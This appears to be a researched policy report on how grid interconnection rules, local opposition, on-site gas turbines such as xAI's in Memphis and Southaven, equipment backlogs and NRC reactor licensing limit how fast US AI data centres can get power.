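The results were not yet available at the start of December 2026. ERCOT was scheduled to file both reports on 10 December, a week before the commission's meeting. In August, ERCOT said that it would miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study results and had not yet worked out a new date. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies warned that the 2027 Texas legislative session could cause further delay, according to Utility Dive.

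### The federal orders

ERCOT is outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the rest of the country has debated the same problem separately. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider a national rule to standardize how large customers connect to the grid. His proposal also covered data centres that share a connection with a power plant, and he suggested studying large customers and power plants together.

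FERC agreed that the problem was urgent. On 18 June 2026, it issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing one common rule. Each operator had to show that its existing rules were still fair without new provisions for large customers, or explain how it would change them. This approach lets FERC build on what each region already has, and it praised SPP for its recent reforms. But a developer may face six sets of rules, and the orders do not cover the parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional operator.

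In its order to PJM, FERC proposes to define a large load as a new customer that draws at least 50 megawatts at one site, through a high-voltage connection. It asks for four things:

- a clear procedure for applications, studies and operation
- published costs for grid upgrades, and a standard contract that reduces the risk of other customers having to pay for them
- services for large customers that are willing to limit their use of the grid at certain times
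- terms for power plants that serve a data centre beside them or close by

FERC also said it did not want to disrupt existing deals, so data centres that have agreements, or are about to sign them, should be able to proceed under the old terms. This protection could matter more than the reforms for AI development over the next year or two.

The order gave PJM 60 days to reply, but the main proposals arrived only in November. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the six operators had filed reforms by then. PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and making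 costs more transparent.

Studying a data centre and a power plant together could reveal savings that separate studies would miss. Suppose a 500-megawatt data centre and a 500-megawatt gas plant apply to connect at neighbouring substations. Separate studies would call for one new line to carry the plant's power away and another to bring power to the data centre. A joint study may show that they need little more than a short link between them. But if either developer then withdraws, the engineers have to redo the study for the other, so a joint process could also have the worst problem of the generator queues.

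FERC still has to decide whether to accept these proposals, and a disagreement over its authority could slow it down. In October 2026, it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had no matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC will impose its own solutions if the operators fail to solve the problems (quoted in Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

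Thirteen months passed between the Energy Department's request and the November proposals, and FERC has not yet approved final rules. Thirteen months is as long as an entire intelligence explosion lasts in some forecasts. But developers could still connect under existing rules during that time, so the slow reform, unlike the Texan pause, did not stop construction.

### Ways to connect sooner

Grid companies build enough lines to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest. Under an arrangement called interruptible service, a customer that can do without some of its power in those hours may be able to connect before anyone builds a new line.

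Suppose a data centre needs 500 megawatts, but the local line can supply only 300 megawatts during the 200 busiest hours of the year. Under ordinary service, the data centre has to wait for an upgrade, whereas interruptible service lets it connect now if it gives up 200 megawatts during those hours, less than 1% of the energy it would use in a year. It can cover the gap with batteries or generators, or slow its computers down. Pausing a training run for a few hours should be easier than turning users away.

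FERC approved a service of this kind for SPP in June 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). Batch Zero includes a similar option, in which ERCOT's control system automatically reduces a data centre's power when nearby lines are full. The customer bears the risk that these cuts become more frequent, since the grid will have fewer hours of spare capacity as more data centres connect on these terms.

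Developers can also place a data centre beside a power plant and connect it on the plant's side of the meter, an arrangement called co-location. Much of the power then doesn't cross the public grid, so fewer lines may need upgrading. But if the data centre takes power from an existing plant, other customers lose that supply, and when the plant breaks down, the data centre may need power from the grid. The dispute over co-location is mostly about who pays for that backup.

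FERC has handled co-location in PJM as a separate case. Following FERC's 2025 orders, PJM has been setting up new services for customers that share a connection with a power plant and can limit what they draw from the grid. The June 2026 order to PJM lets that case continue.

When Batch Zero allocates grid capacity in Texas, it takes into account power that developers generate on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. A 1,000-megawatt data centre that can reliably produce 700 megawatts itself may need only 300 from the grid.

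### Local pauses and public opposition

A data centre with a grid connection still needs land where construction is allowed, and local governments usually decide where that is. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County in northern Virginia voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun already has experience with the industry, as it is part of "data center alley", one of the densest clusters of data centres anywhere.

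Opposition is common in Texas too. In a June 2026 poll by the University of Texas at Austin and the Texas Politics Project, 56% of respondents opposed building data centres in their community, including 42% who were strongly opposed. Opposition was 62% in rural areas. Inside Climate News describes data centres as a flash point in the 2026 midterm elections, and reports that ERCOT's timetable delayed any approval of large data centres until after the vote. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent for governor, called the audit a late response from someone who had invited the industry in.

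Many objectors worry about their electricity bills. If a utility builds a line for a data centre that never opens, or that closes after a few years, the remaining customers may have to pay for it. FERC's June orders ask for contracts to reduce this risk.

Others worry about water, which some data centres use for cooling. The public has little information about how much they use, partly because the industry has not provided the figures. Texas agencies sent operators a survey about water and electricity use, but only 28 companies had replied by August, several months after its release. People also worry about blackouts and power lines. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher and lifelong Republican voter, told a committee of the Texas House that he did not want a transmission line for data centres crossing his family's land, and that he was about to vote for a Democrat because of it.

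Developers have mainly replied by promising to meet the governor's standards, which require them to protect the grid, save water, respect neighbourhoods and cover their own costs. They include Skybox Datacenters of Dallas and Mara, an Austin bitcoin miner that also develops large data centres. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that power companies endorsed ERCOT's batch process. The developers had little choice, because the state could refuse to connect them, so their answers to the audit and the contracts they sign for grid upgrades will be better evidence than their promises.

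### Technical delays and withheld consent

Some of the delay in Texas has technical causes. ERCOT (2026) told the Public Utility Commission that by 20 August it had reviewed 290 dynamic models from developers and found only about 18% acceptable on first review. It missed its own deadline for notifying developers of the errors because it could not process all the files in time and developers had submitted their data in widely varying forms. Each developer with a faulty model then gets 24 days to fix it. Better software could probably catch many of these errors before developers submit their files.

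Some delays come from fixed schedules. Before a large data centre can switch on, ERCOT has to include it in a stability study, which it runs four times a year. A project that misses the 1 November deadline by a day has to wait for the 1 February round, even if the simulation takes only an hour. ERCOT could presumably run the study more often with more staff or better tools.

None of this explains why 17 large projects, mostly data centres, were waiting in August. They had finished every ERCOT process except the final approval to switch on, and they expected to open before the end of 2026. At full size they would draw a combined 6.6 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI data centres already running in the United States. The delay holds back less power than that in the short term, because the projects would take about five years to reach full size and not all of them were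 ready to start in August. But the delay is almost entirely due to withheld approval, and faster engineering would not have shortened it.

The audit as a whole is more mixed. Checking that projects are real should make the joint study more accurate by removing speculative ones. However, ERCOT had planned to make these checks during the study. Now that they come first, each week of checking delays the results by up to a week. The community impact review is mainly about whether Texans will accept the data centres, which nobody can settle with a grid model.

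Officials can also consent quickly. On 10 August, ERCOT asked the commission for an exception for six projects, with about 2 gigawatts of demand, that the pause might have pushed out of the August stability study. The commission granted it ten days later. If Texas decided AI data centres were urgent, it could probably lift the pause just as fast. The new power lines would still take years, and the governor would have to persuade voters, most of whom do not want a data centre nearby.

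## Generating power on site: xAI's Colossus data centres

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the grid can build a power plant for the data centre. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has done this twice, in Memphis, Tennessee, and in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Both times it ran gas turbines for months before it had an air permit. This got it power very quickly but led to a lawsuit that could still force xAI to switch turbines off.

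### Turbines first, permits later

xAI reportedly built Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take at least a year to reach one gigawatt. But Colossus 1 started much smaller than that, and xAI put it in a vacant factory, so it didn't have to build the shell.

Colossus 1 began operating in June 2024, according to *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent local opponents. To power it, xAI installed 35 gas turbines without a permit. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company applied for one the next winter, about six months after it began running the turbines. The county health department approved 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. Images showed 24 on the site at the time, according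 to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025).

The grid connection was ready before the permit. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024, and the new substation was working by May 2025. The turbines in Memphis therefore mostly covered a wait of about eleven months for grid power, much less than the years many developers expect.

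xAI built a separate power plant in Southaven for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. The civil rights organization NAACP sued over the plant, and its court filings include emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator. Most of the dates below come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

| Date | What happened in Southaven |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech buys the site |
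| 25 July 2025 | xAI emails the state regulator about its plan to use turbines |
| 29 July 2025 | The regulator replies that they need no permit |
| 1 August 2025 | The first three turbines are on site |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 turbines are on site and at least nine are running |
| 3 January 2026 | At least 27 turbines are on site, with a capacity of 495 megawatts |
| March 2026 | The state permit board approves 41 permanent turbines |
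| June 2026 | 57 temporary turbines are on site |

xAI therefore went from buying land to having half a gigawatt of turbines on it in about six months, although some of them were not yet running. The June figure comes from court filings, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). If the later turbines are as big as the first 27 on average, 57 of them can produce about a gigawatt. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the computers in Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, which made it the largest operating AI data centre in the world.

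### How an air permit works

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it starts building a major new source of air pollution. In an area that officially meets federal air standards, as Southaven's county does, a gas plant like this one counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause much of the smog in cities.

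The applicant first states how much the plant will emit and uses a computer model to show that the surrounding air will still meet federal standards. The regulator decides which pollution controls are the best available, taking cost and energy use into account, and sets an emission limit that the plant can meet only with such controls. The public can comment before the regulator decides. By law, the review should take no more than a year after the application is complete.

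The best pollution control for gas turbines is often selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which takes time to install. The operator mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. In December 2025, xAI's consultant told the regulator that nine new turbines would not run until they had SCR or a simpler control, water injection. On 8 January the SCR equipment was still incomplete, according to the NAACP. So part of the time a company saves by skipping the permit is time it would have spent installing pollution controls, and faster paperwork would not shorten that work.

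Mississippi processed the Southaven permit quickly. Our Tupelo reports that a state official sent the first draft to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 22 December 2025 and wrote that upper management wanted it out for public comment by 15 January. The board approved it unanimously in March, three weeks after the comment period ended. Even so, if xAI had waited for this permit before bringing in any turbines, it would have started about seven months later than it did, a delay of more than half of a one-year intelligence explosion.

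### The exemption for temporary turbines

xAI maintains that it didn't need a permit for the earlier turbines because they were temporary. In Memphis, officials said that an exemption let the company run them for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported.

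In Mississippi, xAI asked the state's environmental regulator first and had an answer in four days. Jaricus Whitlock, who heads the regulator's air division, accepted in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025) that the turbines were "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would be on site for less than twelve months. He also asked xAI to keep pollution low because of the county's existing air quality.

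The NAACP argues that the state's rules exempt mobile sources, such as cars, trains and construction equipment, but not temporary ones. It also points out that xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to permanent gas and power lines. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

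In a January 2026 rule, the EPA (2026) wrote that a turbine on a trailer can still be stationary, which undermines xAI's argument. But the same rule made temporary turbines easier to use. Operators can keep them on site for up to 24 months with little monitoring, though they can't extend that period by replacing one temporary turbine with another. Temporary turbines may emit nitrogen oxides at 25 parts per million, while a permanent turbine of the same size has to meet a limit of 15 if it runs most of the time. One reason for the lighter rules, according to the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), is that permitting can take longer than the period for which an operator needs temporary power.

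These standards set a minimum for emissions and don't remove the need for a construction permit. A later rule might. The EPA has suggested that it could regulate portable turbines like the engines in construction equipment, and Clark Hill, a law firm, explains that this would exempt them from preconstruction permits. The EPA would first have to adopt emission standards for such turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. (Trinity is the consultant that dealt with the Mississippi regulator for xAI.)

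### What the courts have decided

The NAACP filed its lawsuit in April 2026 and in May asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution while the case continued. In June, the Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed. It submitted a declaration from the Pentagon that the military relies on xAI's model and that keeping it available is "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi's governor also wrote to support the company.

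Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it against the NAACP's will (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October she denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, and that the regulator's letter to xAI does not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

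The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or, if so, what it must do. The court had scheduled a hearing on the emergency order for 24 August. Neither Stan nor *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, mentions any order to switch the turbines off.

Fines alone would probably not deter a company in a hurry. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum, xAI would owe about $3.4 million a day. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus will cost well over $40 billion, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). At that price, a 495-megawatt data centre would cost about $16.5 billion, or $9 million a day if its equipment lasts five years. A developer who expects to earn back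 those costs could pay the fine and still gain by starting early. An order to shut down would be much more serious, since it could leave the chips without power.

xAI kept the permit from delaying the project, but took on the risk of losing its power supply later. The case also shows that officials may move fast once they consider AI important. The state answered in four days, and the federal government argued for the company in court. But private citizens can sue under the Clean Air Act, and a judge decides whether they have a case.

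### Pollution and noise

People who live near the Southaven plant describe its noise as nearly constant. Jason Haley, who can see the turbines from his backyard, played the permit board a recording of the hum and said some of his neighbours had already moved away. In a separate lawsuit, residents say the noise has made them lose sleep and lowered the value of their homes.

They also worry about their health. Nitrogen oxides react in the air to form ozone, which aggravates asthma and other lung diseases, and the turbines emit formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. According to Earthjustice, the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The NAACP adds that ozone in the county and in Memphis already exceeds the federal standard, and that the plant is probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area.

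xAI said in 2025 that its controls would make the Memphis plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to WREG. For Southaven, Whitlock told the board that the permanent plant goes beyond what the law requires and that nobody nearby would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* quotes this defence.

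Much of this disagreement arises because xAI and Whitlock were describing turbines that run under a permit, whereas the NAACP's figures are for the temporary ones. By the NAACP's account, only the 14 smallest of the first 27 turbines have SCR. The other 13 produce 63% of the power and rely on water injection, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions less. The permanent plant could therefore be fairly clean even if the temporary one was not. The NAACP's 1,700 tons is also an estimate of what the turbines could emit in a year, not a measurement.

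Opponents have appealed both permits. They object partly to the speed of the decisions, and the NAACP complained that the Mississippi board met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven.

### Turbines, transformers and gas

A company that builds its own power plant still has to get the equipment, and in 2026 this is often the longest wait. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of equipment and skilled labour threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

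Large gas turbines have the best-known backlog. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for 80 gigawatts of turbines, stretching into 2029. That is roughly four years of production at the rate of about 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach from mid-2026. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to deliver in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A regulator could not shorten either backlog by approving projects faster, because both are in manufacturing.

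xAI avoided the turbine backlog by using small machines. Its turbines produce 13 to 25 megawatts each, and specialist companies rent out such machines and move them between sites. The average wait for transformers evidently doesn't apply to every buyer either, since xAI had at least ten of them in Southaven within nine months of buying the site. It may have used smaller models, or bought ones that somebody else had ordered.

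This approach is hard to copy on a large scale. Epoch AI's highest projection for the power demand of all American AI data centres in late 2027 is 30 gigawatts. Supplying that would take about 1,600 turbines like those in Southaven, which by the NAACP's estimate could emit about 100,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A few companies can rent turbines that are already available, but after that manufacturers have to build more.

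The turbines also need fuel. A one-gigawatt plant that is 35% efficient burns about 230 million cubic feet of gas a day. Thirty such plants would burn about 7 billion, or 6% to 7% of US production. The country could probably supply that, but the gas has to reach the site. A site next to a large pipeline can start quickly, whereas one that needs a new interstate pipeline has to wait for federal approval and construction.

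### Cost and time compared with the grid

On-site power mainly saves time. *AI wants electricity now* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that technology companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. But new power plants spend roughly five years getting through the generator queue. A data centre that joins the grid as a customer may wait less time than a power plant, as Colossus 1 did. Even so, the first Southaven turbines arrived within a month of the land purchase, faster than any ordinary grid connection of that size.

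On-site power usually costs more, because small turbines waste more fuel than large ones and the owner needs spares in case one breaks down. Suppose it costs an extra $50 per megawatt-hour, which would add more than half to a typical industrial power bill. Running a one-gigawatt data centre all year would cost about $440 million more. At Abilene's price per gigawatt, the data centre itself costs about $6.7 billion a year, spread over five years. The extra power cost adds about 7% to that, which is little if the alternative is to open a year or more later.

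Developers who first power a site with turbines, as at Abilene, can keep them as backup once the grid connection is ready. xAI's 15 permitted turbines in Memphis are supposed to be used this way.

### Does power limit AI growth?

Gillett quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as expecting every future data centre to be "power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy projects at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that 50% to 60% of data centre projects would take longer than the one to two years companies hope for.

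Gillett agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but argues that the United States has enough of it. In Gillett's view, the difficulty is connecting data centres and new plants to the grid, so better connection rules would remove much of the problem. This fits the evidence from the queues, but better rules would not help a developer who is waiting for a transformer.

Epoch AI made the strongest case on the other side in December 2025, in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost, so companies can pay far more than other customers to get it sooner. They can get it in several ways, including gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and agreements to use less when the grid is busy. If one runs short, they can pay for another.

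The slow growth of the American grid is also weaker evidence than it seems, because utilities may have built little mainly for lack of demand. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that demand barely grew for about 25 years and that the industry "got out of practice" at building. Colossus 2 is itself good evidence for Epoch AI's view, since it became the largest operating AI data centre in the world about a year after its first turbines arrived, despite a contested permit and the queues elsewhere.

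Burke and Epoch AI could both be right, because total capacity can grow quickly even if half of the planned data centres open late, provided companies plan more than they need. Gillett cites a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute that AI worldwide will need 100 gigawatts in 2030 if it keeps growing at its 2025 rate. Manufacturers can anticipate that demand and have several years to expand.

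An intelligence explosion would give turbine manufacturers much less notice. If AI companies suddenly wanted several times as much power, they could outbid other customers for turbines already on order and get some data centres running within months, but this would only change who gets the turbines. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, planned to raise its output from about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028. Even if AI companies bought all of it, its turbines would add only that much capacity a year. Getting more would require building more turbine factories or switching to another source of power.

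## Licensing a nuclear reactor in the United States

Nuclear reactors are one such source, since they need neither gas nor gas turbines. Google has already agreed to buy power from the reactor developer Kairos, and Microsoft from the nuclear operator Constellation, as Guerra and Khlaaf note in a critical report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. But building a commercial reactor in the United States requires permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear safety.

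In November 2026 the NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, one with a new type of design. The three plants would together produce a little under one gigawatt, about what the computers in Colossus 2 can draw. The first should open in 2030 or 2031.

### What the NRC decides, and in what order

TerraPower received the first of the three permits, for a 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The dates below come from the NRC's *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*.

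| Step at Kemmerer | Date completed |
|---|---|
| TerraPower files its application | 28 March 2024 |
| NRC accepts the application for review | 21 May 2024 |
| Draft safety evaluation | February 2025 |
| Draft environmental impact statement | June 2025 |
| Final environmental impact statement | October 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | December 2025 |
| Hearing | 4 March 2026 |
| Construction permit | 9 March 2026 |

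The NRC's staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then conduct two reviews at the same time. In the safety review, engineers examine whether the plant would keep its radiation contained in normal operation and in an accident, and write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation. In the environmental review, the staff study the plant's effects on water, wildlife and people nearby, publish a draft and respond to public comments.

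An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examines new safety features. It reported on Kemmerer in November 2025, two weeks before the staff finished their safety evaluation (NRC, 2025). The commissioners who head the agency then hold a hearing and vote on the permit.

Kemmerer's permit had to wait for the safety review. The environmental review finished about two months earlier, so shortening it would not have brought the permit forward. The permit came 98 days after the safety evaluation.

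The permit allows TerraPower to build the plant but not to run it. To run it, TerraPower must submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built and obtain an operating licence. According to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*, the commissioners wrote that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design", so TerraPower could have to change the reactor after finishing it.

The same article says that TerraPower expects to complete construction by 28 February 2031 and will seek the operating licence after that. If it waited until then to apply, an 18-month review would push the opening into 2032. The company is aiming for 2030 or 2031, so the review will have to overlap with construction.

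### Parts 50, 52 and 53

A developer can choose among three sets of rules, each named after its part of the federal code. TerraPower used Part 50, which dates from 1956 and has the two stages just described. Part 50 lets construction begin before the design is final, but the owner spends most of the money before learning whether the NRC will allow the plant to operate.

Part 52, introduced in 1989, offers a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The NRC settles most safety questions before construction, so the owner needs a more complete design at the start, and later changes can require new approvals. Developers can also get a site or a standard design approved in advance and reuse that approval. The owners of Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, used Part 52 for their two newest reactors.

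Both sets of rules assume a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. Kemmerer uses liquid sodium, so some requirements did not fit it, and the NRC had to grant four exemptions. Part 53, which the NRC completed in March 2026, works for any type of reactor. Under it, applicants show that their design meets general safety standards, partly by calculating how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. They can also complete licensing in stages, according to the NRC (2026).

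Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects designs to be approved under Part 53 in 18 months or less and the cost of an application to fall by half or more, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC staff's review of Kemmerer took about 18 months under the old process, so the new rules may reduce cost and uncertainty more than they reduce time.

The NRC took more than five years to write Part 53 but finished well before Congress's deadline of the end of 2027.

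### Licensing time and building time

Vogtle's Units 3 and 4 are a useful comparison because both are finished. Their owners filed one application for both units in March 2008, and the NRC issued both licences on 10 February 2012, according to the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*. The construction and operating dates come from the World Nuclear Association's *VOGTLE 3* and *Vogtle 4*.

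| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 | Kemmerer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 31 March 2008 | 31 March 2008 | 28 March 2024 |
| Permission to build | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 | 9 March 2026 |
| Official start of construction | 2 March 2013 | 19 November 2013 | April 2026 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 | Construction due to end by 28 February 2031 |
| Years from application to permission | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
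| Years from permission to the end | 11.5 | 12.2 | 5.0 (planned) |
| Licensing as a share of the total | 25% | 24% | 28% |

Licensing took about a quarter of the total time at Vogtle, and will take a slightly larger share at Kemmerer if construction goes to plan. If construction runs late, as it did at Vogtle, the share will be lower. If the NRC had approved both projects on the day they applied and everything else had taken as long, Vogtle 3 would still have needed eleven and a half years and Kemmerer five.

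Licensing and building are less separate than the table suggests. Construction at the Vogtle site began in 2009, according to the EIA, the Energy Department's statistics agency. The NRC had approved the site that August but did not issue the licences until two and a half years later, so some of the building took place during licensing.

TerraPower overlapped licensing and construction even more. Its reactor is designed to heat molten salt, which later heats steam for the turbines in a separate part of the plant. The NRC agreed that a failure in that part should not endanger the reactor. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, told POWER Magazine that about two-thirds of the plant therefore falls under Wyoming's authority instead of the NRC's. Work on the non-nuclear part began in June 2024, less than a month after the NRC accepted the application, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC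 issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

The figures also exclude the work done before an application. Levesque described TerraPower's filing as the culmination of years of discussions with the NRC. The Energy Department had selected the project for funding in 2020, more than three years before the company applied. The company spent some of that time designing the reactor, which any developer would have to do, and some finding out what the NRC would want to see. Nobody has published how much time each took.

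Kemmerer is already behind schedule, mostly because of a fuel supply problem that has little to do with the NRC. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* gives a completion target of 2030, three years later than the Energy Department first planned. Most of that delay arose because the only commercial supplier of the reactor's special uranium fuel was Russian, and TerraPower announced it in December 2022, before applying for the permit.

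### How fast China builds

Chinese companies usually take five to seven years from pouring a reactor's first concrete to connecting it to the grid. Vogtle 3 took ten. Building it at the typical Chinese pace would have saved roughly four years, about as much as an instant licence would have.

But much of China's speed comes from repetition, since its fast projects mostly use designs that the same companies and suppliers have built before. The first reactor of the same design as Vogtle's, which China built at Sanmen, took about nine years to reach the grid, from 2009 to 2018. China's demonstration high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay also took nine years to reach the grid, and another two to enter commercial operation.

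Kemmerer's five-year plan would match the fast end of the Chinese range with a design that nobody has built on a commercial scale. That looks optimistic, even though the reactor is less than a third the size of one at Vogtle and work on the non-nuclear part started earlier.

A large programme in the United States could benefit from repetition, including in licensing. When Kairos applied to build two test reactors called Hermes 2, NRC staff could reuse much of their work on the first Hermes. The review took 60% less staff time and finished nearly four months early, according to POWER Magazine. An AI company that wanted fifty reactors would do best to order them all in one design, though it would first have to wait for someone to get that design working.

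### The 18-month limit

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing reactors running within 12. It also calls for a complete revision of the commission's regulations. The order accompanied a policy of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

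The order's time limit covers everything from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision. The NRC has so far adopted a narrower version. Its schedules allow 18 months from the end of the acceptance check to the final safety evaluation, which excludes the check itself, the hearing and the commissioners' vote. At Kemmerer, those three steps took about five months and the staff review took about 18, so TerraPower waited 23 months from filing to permit.

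The NRC says it will set binding deadlines for final decisions in a later rule. It has already capped the fees it can charge for a review. It bills applicants by the hour, so under the cap it can no longer recover the full cost of a long review.

Even so, reviews have become faster. The NRC originally scheduled 27 months for Kemmerer. In July 2025, two months after the order, it moved its target for a decision up to the end of the year, then missed that target by a little over two months. The second permit of 2026 went to the Tennessee Valley Authority for a small reactor at Clinch River, after a 14-month review, according to the NRC (2026). The third went to a plant with four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase* (Patel, 2026) gives its date as 9 November.

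The NRC achieved most of this before its new rules were in force. It attributes the faster Kemmerer review to a dedicated core team and to audits, in which staff examine the developer's calculations directly instead of exchanging written questions. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, said the improvement came "without major changes to the regulations". This suggests that much of the old delay came from how the NRC organized its work. Unless AI does much of the reading, the NRC may find it hard to maintain this pace with fifty applications at once, because a core team can work on only one project at a time.

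Existing plants offer a quicker route to more nuclear power. The NRC schedules 6 to 12 months for its safety evaluation of a proposed increase in a reactor's output, and 18 months for a restart. It has approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, the first time it has allowed a plant in decommissioning to return to service, but few closed reactors in the country are in good enough condition to restart. The NRC also renewed the licences of 18 reactors in the year after the order, according to the NRC (2026). These renewals secure nearly 17 gigawatts for another 20 years but add no capacity.

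### Simpler hearings

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it permits a new power reactor, even if nobody objects, but does not specify how to conduct it. Since the early 1970s, the NRC's rules had required whoever presided to make several findings about the environmental review, such as whether the plant's benefits outweighed its costs. The agency added these requirements after a court ruled in 1971 that it could not leave environmental issues out of its hearings.

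A rule that took effect on 15 May 2026 removes those findings. The NRC (2026) concluded that the court had only required it to treat environmental and safety issues alike, and the agency no longer required findings on safety. The main benefit is that the NRC can now hold the hearing before the staff have finished their review, so the hearing no longer has to delay the license. This could save a project like Kemmerer up to three months, but probably less, since the commissioners still have to read the safety evaluation and vote.

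The NRC holds a contested hearing when its judges agree to hear a specific objection from somebody such as a neighbour or an environmental group. These hearings have often lasted years. Under a second rule, completed on 30 October 2026, the NRC sorts them into three tracks by complexity and aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months. Judges will start as soon as they have agreed to hear an objection instead of waiting for the staff's technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

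The executive order also told the NRC to cut its advisory committee back to the minimum required by law. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter article for investors, reports that a new rule ends the committee's mandatory review of licence renewals. The rule is open for public comment until 17 December. For new designs, cutting the committee's review would save little time if the committee works as it did at Kemmerer, where its review overlapped with the staff's.

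### The rules due by 23 November 2026

The order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations. The agency normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years over each, but by May 2026 it had 33 under way, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). One of the later proposals ran to 339 pages (Martucci, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, 2026).

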